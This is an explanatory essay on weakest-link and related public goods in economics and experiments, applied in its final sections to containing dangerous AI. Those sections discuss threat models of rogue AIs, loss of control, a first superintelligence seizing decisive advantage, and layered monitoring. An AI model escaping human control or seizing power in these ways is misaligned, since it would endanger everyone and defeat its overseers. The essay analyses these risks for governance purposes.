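# Weakest-link global public goods and the problem of containing dangerous AI

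## What is a weakest-link public good?

A weakest-link public good is a shared benefit whose level depends on whoever contributes least to it. The idea belongs to public economics, which studies taxes, government spending and the things that markets supply badly, and it refines the older idea of a public good.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. The economist Scott Barrett uses stargazing as an example in the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person watching a meteor shower takes nothing from the next, and when a town dims its street lamps, everyone who looks up gets the darker sky, even those who left their own floodlights on.

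People tend to supply too little of a public good because they are in that household's position. It gets nearly the same sky as the neighbours who switched off their floodlights, so it has little reason to switch off its own. Economists call enjoying a good while leaving others to provide it free riding. If most households reason this way, the sky stays bright, even though every one of them would gladly have given up a floodlight to see the stars.

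A national government can tax people to pay for an army, which protects taxpayers and tax evaders alike, and it can prosecute the evaders. No comparable authority can make states contribute to global public goods, which reach the whole world. The United Nations cannot levy taxes, and a state that dislikes a treaty can decline to join it. Barrett therefore attributes the shortage of global public goods to both free riding and state sovereignty.

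Some things, such as high-seas fisheries, only resemble public goods. Any country's boats may fish there, but a licence system could in principle keep some of them out, which would be impossible with a true public good. Each fish that one boat lands is also unavailable to the others.

### The island of Anarchia

In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in ways other than addition. Economists had long assumed that the amount of the good was the sum of what everyone put in. Hirshleifer illustrated his point with a story about an imaginary island, Anarchia, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Anarchia is low-lying, and a rise in the sea would destroy it. Each inhabitant can build a dike, but once the sea tops the lowest stretch, the whole island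 floods. Building higher than the lowest stretch adds no protection.

Hirshleifer's term for the rule that turns individual contributions into the amount everyone gets was "social composition function". Aggregation rule is a plainer name for it. Write x₁, x₂, … xₙ for the contributions of n people and G for the amount of the good that each of them enjoys. Three rules then cover the pure cases:

- Summation good: G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
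- Weakest-link good: G = min(x₁, x₂, … xₙ), the smallest contribution
- Best-shot good: G = max(x₁, x₂, … xₙ), the largest contribution

Suppose three owners contribute 2, 5 and 9. The first row of the table gives the result under each rule, and the other rows change one contribution at a time.

| Contributions | Sum | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9 | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| 3, 5, 9 | 17 | 3 | 9 |
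| 2, 5, 10 | 17 | 2 | 10 |
| 0, 5, 9 | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| 2, 5, 0 | 7 | 0 | 5 |

Under summation, each unit adds the same amount, whoever contributes it. Under the minimum rule, the three owners' contributions of 2, 5 and 9 total 16 units but produce a dike of height 2, which needs only 6 units, so the other 10 are wasted. Only the owner who contributed 2 can raise the height by acting alone. Under the maximum rule, the contributions of 2 and 5 are wasted. The owner who contributed 9 can raise the height with any further unit, while each of the others would first have to exceed 9.

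In the last row, the most generous owner stops contributing, and the weakest-link good disappears, just as it does when the least generous owner stops. Any of the three can become the weakest link by contributing less than the others, so each has a veto over the whole good.

The rule depends on how the good works, so the same contributions can fall under any of the three. Economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a paper on computer systems whose reliability depends on many programmers and administrators, illustrates the rules with a city under attack. If the city's safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, the sum of the builders' efforts counts. If the wall varies in height and its lowest point decides whether the defence holds, the minimum counts. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, the maximum counts.

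Brooks retells the story of Anarchia but argues that it is a poor example of a weakest-link public good. If two owners split a square island down the middle, each has a shoreline two side-lengths long. The more nervous owner can enclose his land by building a third side-length of wall along the boundary. Each unit of height then costs him half as much again, but his safety no longer depends on his neighbour, who may build a low dike, or none, or (in Brooks's telling) take to the sea. The two owners can then have different amounts of protection, so the minimum rule fails. They would still do well to cooperate, because a shared dike around the coast takes four side-lengths of wall, while building separately takes five (three for the first owner and two for the second, who shelters behind the boundary wall). But this is an ordinary saving from building together, and a much weaker reason to cooperate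 than the danger that one lazy owner floods everyone.

Brooks makes the same objection to most of the standard examples, including a convoy that moves at the speed of its slowest ship and a pretty village spoiled by one eyesore. The objection seems right, but it only restricts the minimum rule to cases where nobody can buy the protection separately. Hirshleifer's story still holds if the island is too small to partition or a boundary wall would cost more than the land. In other cases, we need to check what careful people can do to protect themselves as well as what careless people fail to do.

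### Weaker-link and threshold goods

Pure minimum and maximum rules seem to be rare in international affairs. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, think that softer versions fit more cases. With a weaker-link good, the lowest contributions have the most effect on the level but do not determine it alone. In one of their numerical examples, two countries each get a benefit of 2 when only one of them contributes a unit. A second unit from the same country raises the benefit to 3, while a second unit from the other country raises it to 4. If the good were a pure weakest-link good, neither country would benefit until both contributed. Pest control is also a weaker-link good, and so is protection against computer viruses, since a careful user on a careless network is still somewhat safer than a careless user.

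Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his earlier paper, gives a formula for this middle ground. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest and multiply each by a weight, with the weights falling along the way:

G = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weighted sum equals the plain sum when every weight is 1, and the minimum when the first weight is 1 and the others are 0. Illustrative weights of 1, ½ and ¼ turn contributions of 2, 5 and 9 into 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75, which lies between the weakest-link result of 2 and the summation result of 16. Whether a good is "weakest-link" is therefore partly a matter of degree, and people who disagree about it may be disagreeing about the size of w₂, the weight on the second-smallest contribution.

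A threshold good is provided only once contributions reach a certain total. Peacekeeping is roughly like this, since keeping two armies apart takes a force of a certain size. If the threshold is 12, contributions of 2, 5 and 9 are enough. The owner who gives 2 could drop out without harm (5 + 9 = 14), but the owner who gives 5 could not (2 + 9 = 11). Some small contributors are therefore not needed, whereas under the minimum rule they always are.

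### When the contributors are states

Hirshleifer's islanders are private landowners, but Barrett applied the same distinction to governments in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). His categories have become a common way to sort global problems by how many states must act.

Deflecting an asteroid is Barrett's example of a best-shot good, which he calls a "single best effort". One state with a suitable rocket can save everybody, even if no other state helps. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, because the virus can spread again from any country where it survives. Slowing climate change is a summation good, which Barrett calls an "aggregate effort". In a review of Barrett's book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) notes that the world could slow climate change without Monaco or Montenegro, since neither emits enough to matter. But if either country still had cases of polio, it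 would have to take part for eradication to succeed.

These labels apply to particular goods rather than whole problems, and a single problem such as polio can involve several goods. The knowledge of how to make a polio vaccine came from a few laboratories and then served the whole world, so it is at or near the best-shot end. Using the vaccine to eradicate polio is a weakest-link task.

Barrett also defines some classes by what states agree to do, regardless of how their contributions combine. One is coordination, where states mainly need a common standard. The Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), an announcement of a talk he gave that year, mentions international time as an example. Another class is mutual restraint, which the book's table of contents describes as "agreeing what states ought not to do". A state contributes by not doing something, and gives up whatever it would have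 gained by doing it.

One of Barrett's cases is a worldwide ban on the reproductive cloning of humans. He reasons that most people oppose such cloning, so most people would benefit from a ban. Anomaly does not dispute this but objects when Barrett extends the argument to medical cloning and genetic enhancement. Few people anywhere have an informed opinion on those, and Anomaly thinks Barrett has moved from what people collectively want to what a moral theory holds that they should want. That is a fair point about restraint in general. Islanders obviously want a dike to keep them dry, but when some people value an activity, somebody has to show that abstaining from it leaves nearly everyone better off before it makes sense to call the abstention a public good.

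Mutual restraint is also often confused with a weakest-link good, but it is one only when a single breach defeats its purpose. When countries give up chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants and propellants that thin the ozone layer, a small country that keeps using them thins the layer only slightly. Each country's contribution adds to the total, so Barrett counts this as an aggregate effort. But if a ban is meant to ensure that no cloned child is ever born, one clinic in one country can defeat its purpose entirely.

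### The rule and the willingness to pay

An aggregation rule describes how a public good is produced, which is a separate matter from who is willing to pay for it. Barrett's 2006 chapter likewise lists a public good's "technology of supply" separately from its costs and benefits.

Vaccines show that two goods with the same aggregation rule can differ in whether any country has reason to provide them. Let C be the cost of developing a vaccine, and let B₁ be the benefit to the country that gains most from it. If B₁ is greater than C, that country has reason to pay the whole cost, and the rest of the world gets the knowledge free. Barrett says this was true of the polio vaccine, with the United States as the country that gained most. For a tropical disease that spares the rich countries, one successful laboratory would still be enough, so the aggregation rule is the same. But B₁ may be smaller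 than C even if the total benefit to all countries exceeds C, and then no country has reason to pay alone. Barrett quotes an estimate that 90 percent of the disease burden falls on the world's poorest people, and that only 10 percent of global research funds went to that share of the burden in 2000.

The owner of the lowest stretch of wall on Anarchia may be poor or careless, or he may have a boat and not mind the water. Whatever his reason, the height of his stretch determines who floods. The weakest-link formula includes only how high he builds, not why. His reasons still matter to a neighbour who wants him to build higher, because a poor owner might accept bricks while one with a boat might not.

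Among states, the weakest link is often a government that cannot do its part. Anomaly notes that this gives richer states some reason to help poorer ones become stable. Unlike Barrett, he adds that each rich state would prefer that the others paid for this help. Because the help depends on the total they contribute, an effort to strengthen the weakest link can itself suffer from free riding.

Suppose the good is a world in which nobody builds, releases or loses control of an AI system that could cause a global catastrophe. Does providing it for everyone depend only on the least careful developer, or also on all developers' combined caution and the best available defences?

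## How do people and states behave when the lowest contribution decides the result?

The aggregation rule matters for containing AI because it changes each party's incentives. A state that would profit from breaking an agreement will keep it only under threat of a penalty, whereas a willing state that distrusts the others mainly needs evidence that they will comply.

### What each party gains by contributing

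Suppose each of n parties either contributes one unit, at a cost c, or contributes nothing. Each party gets a benefit b for every unit of the good that results.

Under summation, each unit a party contributes adds one to the total. The party gains b and loses c, so contributing changes its payoff by b − c, whatever the others do. If b is smaller than c, contributing nothing is always the best choice. With ten parties, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 0.4, each party ends up with 4 − 1 = 3 if all contribute. A party that drops out gets 3.6, because it saves 1 and loses only 0.4. If all ten reason this way, each gets 0. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

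Under the minimum rule, the good appears only if everyone contributes. Brooks reprints a textbook example with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, which gives each party these payoffs:

| | All the others contribute | At least one other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 1 | −1 |
| Do not contribute | 0 | 0 |

A party that drops out while the others contribute saves 1 but loses 2, because the good disappears for it too. A party that contributes when someone else doesn't wastes its contribution of 1. Everyone contributing and no one contributing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that no party can gain by changing only its own choice. This is an assurance game, in which each party wants to contribute if it expects the others to, and not otherwise.

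Contributions often vary in amount, like the height of a dike. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) analyzes this case. Each party has a level it would like best if everybody matched it, and any shared level from zero up to the lowest of those preferred levels is an equilibrium. Building above the shared level wastes money, as on Anarchia, and building below it lowers the level for everyone, including the builder. Everyone is better off at the top of that range than anywhere else in it, so the parties agree on which equilibrium to aim for.

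Under the maximum rule, with the same benefit of 2 and cost of 1, a party that contributes when nobody else does gets 1 instead of 0. If somebody else has already contributed, a second contribution costs 1 and adds nothing. In equilibrium one party provides the good and gets 1 while the rest free-ride and get 2, so everyone would rather that somebody else provided it.

Hirshleifer thought the minimum rule the most promising of the three. As Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt summarise his argument, nobody can free-ride on a weakest-link good, so everybody has an incentive to contribute the efficient amount. Applied to states, this would mean that a treaty needs no penalties once everyone has joined, because a government that cheated would lose the good along with everyone else. (That assumes every government values the good above the cost of its own part, and whether AI developers do is a separate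 question.)

### How much trust a party needs

Contributing is risky because a party loses what it spent if any other party fails to contribute, which is the −1 in the table. Let P be the probability that all the other n − 1 parties contribute. A party that contributes can expect b × P − c, where b is the benefit and c is the cost. Staying out yields zero, so contributing has the higher expected payoff only if P is greater than c/b.

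If the party thinks that each of the others will contribute with probability p, independently of the rest, then P = pⁿ⁻¹. Contributing is then worthwhile only if p is greater than (c/b) raised to the power 1/(n − 1). This is the minimum trust in each other party, for three ratios of cost to benefit:

| Number of parties | Cost is half the benefit | Cost is a tenth | Cost is a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
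| 2 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 71% | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 93% | 77% | 60% |
| 20 | 96% | 89% | 78% |

A party in a group of twenty that thinks each of the others is 90 percent likely to contribute should expect all nineteen to do so only about 14 percent of the time. If contributing costs half of what the good is worth, the party should stay out, although it wants the good. Even when the good is worth a hundred times the cost, each member must think each of the others is at least 78 percent likely to contribute before contributing is worthwhile.

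This result depends heavily on the assumption that the parties act independently. If a party expects the others either all to join or all to stay out, then P is the chance that they all join, and it no longer shrinks as the group grows. Anything that makes the parties act together therefore partly substitutes for trust. Arce and Sandler think that treaties and alliances can do this by providing a free signal that every member can act on, which helps the members avoid the worst mismatches.

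A party may also doubt the others because it doesn't know their costs. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) models parties that each know only their own cost of contributing. Each party raises its contribution only as long as the marginal benefit, multiplied by the chance that everyone else will contribute at least as much, covers its marginal cost. The paper's formula can be used to separate two effects of group size. Suppose that a party with no costs would choose a level of 1, a party with a cost of 1 would contribute nothing, and about four in five parties have costs below 0.1. If everyone knew everyone's costs, the average level would be 0.83 with two parties, 0.67 with five and 0.50 with ten, because a larger group is more likely to include a party with a high cost. When costs are private, the averages are 0.82, 0.55 and 0.09, so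 with ten parties uncertainty about costs removes most of what the highest-cost party would have allowed.

Communication can solve this problem in the model, but only if the parties can share enough detail. When each can reveal its exact cost, honesty is an equilibrium and the group does as well as if it had known everything from the start. When the parties can say only whether their circumstances are favourable, which represents governments that keep details secret, there is no equilibrium in which they tell the truth.

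All of this assumes the pure minimum rule, and free riding can return if the rule is slightly softer. Arce and Sandler give an example of a weaker-link good in which each unit costs its contributor 2. Both countries get a benefit of 3 if one contributes a unit and 4 if both do. Once one country has contributed, the other gets 3 by doing nothing and 4 − 2 = 2 by contributing, so it rides free.

Cornes and Hartley reach a similar conclusion for identical parties, using a smooth formula that can approximate the minimum as closely as one likes. When all parties contribute the same amount, a little extra from one raises the level by only about 1/n of that extra, so each party holds back much as it would under summation. For parties with an income of 12 that value private spending and the good equally, the best shared level is 6. Two such parties each contribute 4, and ten each contribute about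 1.1. With a perfectly sharp minimum, 6 remains an equilibrium for any number of parties. It is an open question which description fits a given real problem better, but a planner who expects that equilibrium to be self-enforcing is assuming a very sharp minimum.

### Laboratory groups

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran an early test of the three rules. They expected free riding to be least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under the best-shot rule. The results strongly confirmed this when subjects contributed in sequence. When subjects made sealed choices at the same time, they came only partway to the theoretical ideal, probably because a person who moves second can see the first contribution and doesn't need trust. Cartwright and colleagues point out that the confirmation came from two-player games,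 where the least trust is needed.

The best-known experiment used much larger groups. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 students choose an "effort" from 1 to 7, without talking to each other. After each round the experimenters announced the group's lowest choice, and each student earned:

payoff = $0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)

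Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. One more unit of effort costs ten cents and earns twenty if everyone else matches it, so the ratio of cost to benefit is one half. By the trust calculation, to choose the extra unit, a member of a group of fifteen would have to be about 95 percent confident that each of the others will match it.

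In all seven groups, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. By the tenth round, 72 percent of the students were choosing 1.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the collapse. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that when the experimenters removed the cost of effort, 84 percent of the students chose 7 immediately, and 96 percent did by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 percent were choosing 1 within five rounds. Crawford argues that a player will choose 7 only if it seems so obviously right that all the others will also think it obvious to everyone. People think this likely in a small group and unlikely in a large one, and their doubts lead them to choose lower numbers, which confirms the doubts.

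Pairs did far better. When the same two students played together in every round, 12 of 14 pairs reached the top level. When the experimenters reshuffled the pairs each round, choices showed no clear trend, so having only one partner was not enough to get students to the top level. A student who will meet the same partner again can risk choosing 7 for a round or two in the hope that the partner will follow.

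In another set of games, with nine players, payoffs depended on the group's middle choice instead of its lowest. Those groups didn't collapse. With a few minor exceptions, they settled on the middle choice from the first round. One pessimist is enough to lower a group's minimum but can't move the middle of nine choices.

Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), collects the results of several experiments with efforts from 1 to 7. By the fifth round, the groups' lowest choices were as follows:

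| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

A third person already does most of the damage.

Weber noticed that large firms and communities often coordinate well, which is puzzling if large groups always fail. He suspected that they succeed because they start small. He tested this with groups of twelve students, letting only two play at first. After several rounds he began adding the others, nearly always one by one, on a schedule that everyone knew in advance. In nine sessions the newcomers had seen the earlier results before they joined, and in three they had waited in another room without seeing them.

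In the five groups that started with all twelve players, the lowest choice fell to 1. Nine other groups grew by adding newcomers who knew the group's history. Three of these kept the lowest choice at 7 as they grew to twelve people, which no earlier experiment had produced. One held at 5 and another at 3 until near the end, and the other four fell to 1. In all three groups whose newcomers didn't know the history, the lowest choice was 1 by the time the group reached eight people.

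Growth is therefore a fragile remedy. Across all twelve sessions the lowest choice dropped 34 times, and 24 of those drops came just as somebody joined. One group seems to have concluded that the lowest choice falls by one whenever the group grows, and its members began to act on this rule in advance. The sample is also small. When Weber treated each session as a single observation, the advantage of groups with a known history was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The comparison with uninformed newcomers is more persuasive because all of those sessions failed, and in each at least six of the ten newcomers opened with a choice below 7.

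We can't infer how fifteen governments would behave from students earning a dollar a round. Governments can negotiate for years, inspect each other and make promises in public, while the students couldn't speak. But Weber notes that large groups find coordination difficult even when their members can communicate, though communication helps small ones. He also has no recipe for a large group that has already settled on the lowest effort, beyond the suggestion that somebody might temporarily change the payoffs. Making effort free did roughly that for van Huyck and colleagues' students, but their high effort disappeared as soon as the cost returned.

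### Rich, poor and indifferent parties

The students in these experiments all faced the same payoffs, but states face different ones. Under the minimum rule, the state that wants the lowest level of the public good limits the level for everyone. Trust can't raise the level further, because that state wouldn't want to contribute more even if it trusted the others to.

A richer party can make itself better off by giving income to a poorer one, because the gift can raise the lowest contribution. Suppose two parties have incomes of 4 and 12, and each one's satisfaction equals its private spending multiplied by the level of the good. (Cornes and Hartley use preferences of this kind.) Each party would then like to spend half its income on the good, so the poorer one wants a level of 2 and the richer one a level of 6. The lower contribution sets the level at 2, and the richer party's satisfaction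 is 10 × 2 = 20. If the richer party gives the poorer one 2 units of income, the poorer party has 6 and contributes 3. The richer party has 10 left and contributes 3 to match, so its satisfaction rises to 7 × 3 = 21.

The richer party could instead spend the 2 units building part of the poorer party's stretch of dike, a gift in kind. But the poorer party would then add only 1 unit of its own and keep 3. The result is the same as if the gift were money, because it frees up money that the poorer party would have spent on the dike.

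The two kinds of gift differ when the recipient cares less about the good. Suppose that the poorer party would spend only a quarter of its income on the dike. This table compares the two recipients, and the number after each level is the richer party's satisfaction:

| Gift | Recipient who spends half its income on the good | Recipient who spends a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | level 2 (20) | level 1 (11) |
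| 2 units of money | level 3 (21) | level 1.5 (12.75) |
| 2 units in kind | level 3 (21) | level 2 (16) |

The less interested recipient spends three quarters of a cash gift on something else. It can't do that with bricks, so the dike rises to 2 even though the recipient adds nothing. Help in kind therefore raises provision of the good more than cash does when it exceeds what the recipient would have spent on the good if given the same amount in cash. An owner who doesn't mind the water at all will spend none of a cash gift on his dike, but may let his neighbours' masons onto his land to build it.

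Whether to build for a recipient or give it cash also depends on cost. A giver with better engineers can build higher on the same budget by doing the work itself, while a recipient with cheap local labour may build higher if given the cash. Cornes and Hartley cite papers by Vicary and Sandler on weakest-link games in which players can make transfers.

Under the minimum rule it makes sense to give to whoever is likely to fail, but under the maximum, or best-shot, rule it makes sense to give to whoever is likely to provide the good. In Cornes and Hartley's best-shot example, two parties have incomes of 8 each. If the first expects to be the provider, both parties gain if it gives 4 units to the second, which then provides a level of 6, where the first would have provided only 4.

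These calculations assume that the giver knows what the recipient wants. Arce and Sandler analyze only identical countries, partly because countries that differ have reason to misrepresent their preferences. A government that could afford its share may claim to be too poor, or not to care about the good, if it expects others to pay. The minimum rule makes this claim effective, because the others lose the good if they refuse to pay and the claim is true.

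### Groups that can shut people out

Some of the most encouraging results come from groups whose members can choose whom they play with. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), players could leave their group and groups could merge, in a weakest-link game that paid more to larger groups. Large groups at the efficient level prevailed in most communities. Small "seed" groups formed first and seem to have established a norm of full effort, with enough mutual trust that an occasional drop in effort didn't cause a panic. Players who had doubts at first eventually came round.

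Unlike the students in van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, players in some games can leave a low contributor, whose choice then no longer affects them. Brooks's nervous landowner did the same when he walled off his half of the island.

No such remedy exists when the harm is global. A state that stays out of an agreement, or that the members expel, still sets the level of protection for everyone if its failure reaches the whole world. An expelled state may lose trade or prestige, which at most gives it a reason to comply.

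Weber's growing groups have the same limitation, although nobody in them could expel anyone. While two students played, the other ten waited and could not affect the pair's earnings. The pair could reach 7, earn the full $0.90 a round and show the newcomers a record of success. If all twelve had counted from the first round, the most doubtful player's choice would have limited the pair's earnings. A few careful states that hope to build a larger agreement in this way can show outsiders that they keep their promises. But unless restraint by a few already reduces the danger, they cannot show that keeping those promises benefits them.

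## Is preventing an AI catastrophe a weakest-link good?

Whether a few careful states can reduce the danger from AI by their own restraint depends on the aggregation rule, which many calls for global cooperation don't address. For example, Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 called AI safety a global public good because the risks are global. Their statement, which Gardels reprints in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, is right about who would benefit. But a stable climate and the end of polio also benefit everyone, and their aggregation rules differ.

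### Different rules for different parts of AI safety

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues consider the weakest-link rule and sort parts of AI safety under three headings that match Barrett's. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the report with other partners in March 2025.

Their "aggregate efforts" category covers shared standards for assessing whether an AI system is safe. They compare these with the rules on chlorofluorocarbons, which needed both the producing and the consuming countries. Their "weakest link" category covers basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI. They compare this with disease surveillance, since an outbreak can start in one place and cross borders. Their "single best-shot" category covers fundamental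 technical advances that one laboratory can make and everyone can then use, for example in formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified).

The sorting is useful, but two of the examples don't fit neatly into their categories. Blomquist and colleagues want broad participation in safety standards partly because developers may otherwise move to places with lighter rules ("regulatory flight"). If developers can move freely, one permissive country could host them all, so the standards begin to look like a weakest-link good. And a technical advance protects people only from the developers who adopt it. Global News makes this point about the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for AI systems that have no goals of their own, since one country, company or person could still build a system that ignores the design. The polio vaccine raised the same difficulty.

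Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which better tools for understanding what a model is doing may also help people build more powerful and riskier models. A laboratory that shares such a tool makes careful developers safer but may also make careless ones more capable.

Their account of incentives fits summation best. They expect companies and states to free-ride on each other's safety work, and they liken rival states' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Under a strict weakest-link rule, no party can benefit from the others' safety work while neglecting its own. So either AI safety isn't a weakest-link good overall, or some parties gain more from neglecting it than they would lose from the result.

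Blomquist and colleagues don't settle which. They write that the choice and combination of approaches should reflect technical realities and political feasibility. One of their closing research questions is what minimum safety requirements must hold universally to prevent catastrophic accidents or misuse. That question is crucial if preventing an AI catastrophe is a weakest-link good.

### The claim that one builder is enough

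Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the strongest version of the weakest-link claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about uncontrollable AI for many years, and Nate Soares is president of MIRI, a research institute that works on the problem. They write that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet, builds an artificial superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) with roughly today's techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

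On this view, a developer can contribute to safety only by not building, because careful builders fail just as careless ones do. If each developer scores 1 for not building and 0 for building, the world's safety is the lowest score, as with the ban on cloning.

The claim is narrower than the book's title suggests. It applies only to superintelligence built with present methods and understanding, so a developer with much better methods would fall outside it. It also depends on an assumption about how likely failure is. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* identifies this as the assumption that any superintelligence built with current methods would end humanity. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, gives a milder version, in which a misaligned system (one whose goals diverge from what people want)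 is merely more likely than an aligned one. A reader who accepts only the milder version sees failure as probable rather than certain, and so needs a rule that can handle probabilities.

Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, also treats the danger as global but divides it into three risks: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. He argues that societies will flourish alongside advanced AI only if they manage it as a global public good.

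Bengio's three risks are global in the same sense, but they don't share an aggregation rule, because different people would have to act to prevent each one. Almost anybody with access to a dangerous system might cause chaos, so preventing it takes either very wide restraint or good defences. Only a few leading companies and governments could concentrate power. A rogue AI could come from any developer able to build one. The remedies can also conflict, because an authority with enough reach to stop every weak actor might itself hold dangerous power.

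### Four ways a catastrophe could unfold

The rule depends on what happens after something goes wrong:

| If this is true | Safety depends mainly on | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure is global and irreversible | Whether any developer fails | Weakest-link |
| The first superintelligence settles the outcome | How careful the leader is | The leader's contribution alone |
| Defenders can contain failures | How good the best defence is | Best-shot |
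| Harms add up gradually | Everyone's conduct together | Summation |

**Any failure is global and irreversible.** Both properties have to hold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as advanced AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. This definition covers irreversibility but not global reach, since a program could permanently escape its makers' control and still be only a nuisance. According to the same document, current systems are not capable enough to cause a loss of control, though evidence of worrying component abilities is growing, and assessing the risk is much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. Nobody has observed a global and irreversible failure, so the belief that any failure would be both rests on argument.

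*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) applies the weakest-link idea to regulation and calls it the "barrel effect", after the barrel that holds water only up to its shortest stave. It argues that a regulatory gap in any one country could become a systemic risk for the world, because a few places hold most AI capability and the technology crosses borders. But a country with no AI law and no capable developer endangers nobody until a developer moves there or somebody brings the technology in. The relevant weakest link is the least careful party able to cause a catastrophe, which may not be the country with the weakest law.

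A smaller disaster could also hurt every developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole AI industry by causing an accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and turning the public against AI. The industry's reputation is then close to a weakest-link good for the firms in it. But a firm that cuts corners keeps all of the savings and bears only part of the damage, so the paper predicts that firms will take much less care than would be efficient. As one remedy, it considers making the firms collectively liable for losses left over after a catastrophe. Hirshleifer's optimism about weakest-link goods assumed that a party loses more if the good fails than it saves by skimping, which may not be true of competing firms.

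**The first superintelligence may settle the outcome.** The Australian Treasury lecture warns that a government or company with machine intelligence far beyond the human level might gain such an advantage that ordinary competition and negotiation stop working. If so, it hardly matters how careful the developers in second and third place are.

Under this rule, the world gets the level of care of whichever developer finishes first, which need not be the minimum or the maximum. With three developers whose levels of care are 2, 5 and 9, the world gets 9 if the most careful one finishes first and 2 if the least careful one does. Care takes time, so the least careful developer has some advantage in a race, and the leader's care may often be the minimum. But that depends on the conditions of the race, and might change if the most careful developer had more computing power or a long head start.

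Yoshua Bengio's *How Rogue AIs May Arise* raises the possibility that people learn to build a safe superintelligence and still can't prevent others from building a dangerous one. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that a real superintelligence would take care of such risks. The commenter saw the main danger in an earlier period, when aligned systems exist but are too weak or too poorly coordinated to stop a misaligned one from improving itself rapidly. They disagree about whether the leader's advantage would be large enough, and come soon enough, to protect everyone.

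A leader able to do that could also use its power for other purposes. Bengio (2024), in *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, asked who would control such power, for what ends, and whether it could threaten democracy. So the leader must build its system carefully and use it with restraint.

Self-interest may not make a leader careful enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals, one of which can deploy a powerful AI system first. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π it goes safely and the leader wins a prize worth V; otherwise both rivals suffer a loss D. If the winner takes everything, the leader gains from deploying when

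V > [I + (1 − π)D] / π

whereas the two of them together gain only when

V > [I + 2(1 − π)D] / π

Suppose that I is 10, D is 100 and the system is safe with probability 0.9. The leader deploys for any prize above 22.2, but the leader and its rival together gain only if the prize exceeds 33.3. With a prize of 30, the leader expects 27 − 10 − 10 = 7, and its rival expects to lose 10. The leader therefore deploys too early even though it fully counts its own expected loss from a catastrophe. The model leaves out the rest of humanity, and including it would widen the gap between the two thresholds enormously.

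**Defenders can contain failures.** The Australian Treasury lecture models the probability of extinction as rising with the stock of dangerous capability and falling with the stock of defensive capacity. In this model, one careless developer adds to dangerous capability, but others can offset the added risk by building defensive capacity.

Defences make everyone else's safety depend less on the weakest link only if they work against threats that other people create. The lecture's list of defences against engineered diseases includes surveillance, rapid diagnosis and vaccines, which protect people from a pathogen that somebody else made. For AI, the list includes research on alignment, evaluations and monitoring. Most of these make a developer's own systems safer, and a careless developer can leave them out.

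A single state might, for selfish reasons, supply defences that also protect other countries, as the United States did with the polio vaccine. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for parties that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever the others do. A software patch could be such a good, since the state that pays for it can let everybody install it, whereas a network of hospitals mainly protects the country that builds it.

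Several imperfect defences can also work much better together than any one alone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)* surveyed 272 experts, who gave primary responsibility to AI developers and governance bodies, but also gave moderate to high responsibility to deployers, infrastructure providers and users for many risks. If a developer's safeguards miss 10 percent of dangerous requests, a cloud company's monitoring misses 20 percent of those, and the user's own checks miss 20 percent of what is left, only 0.4 percent get through. The paper notes that when many parties share responsibility, they may all fail to accept it.

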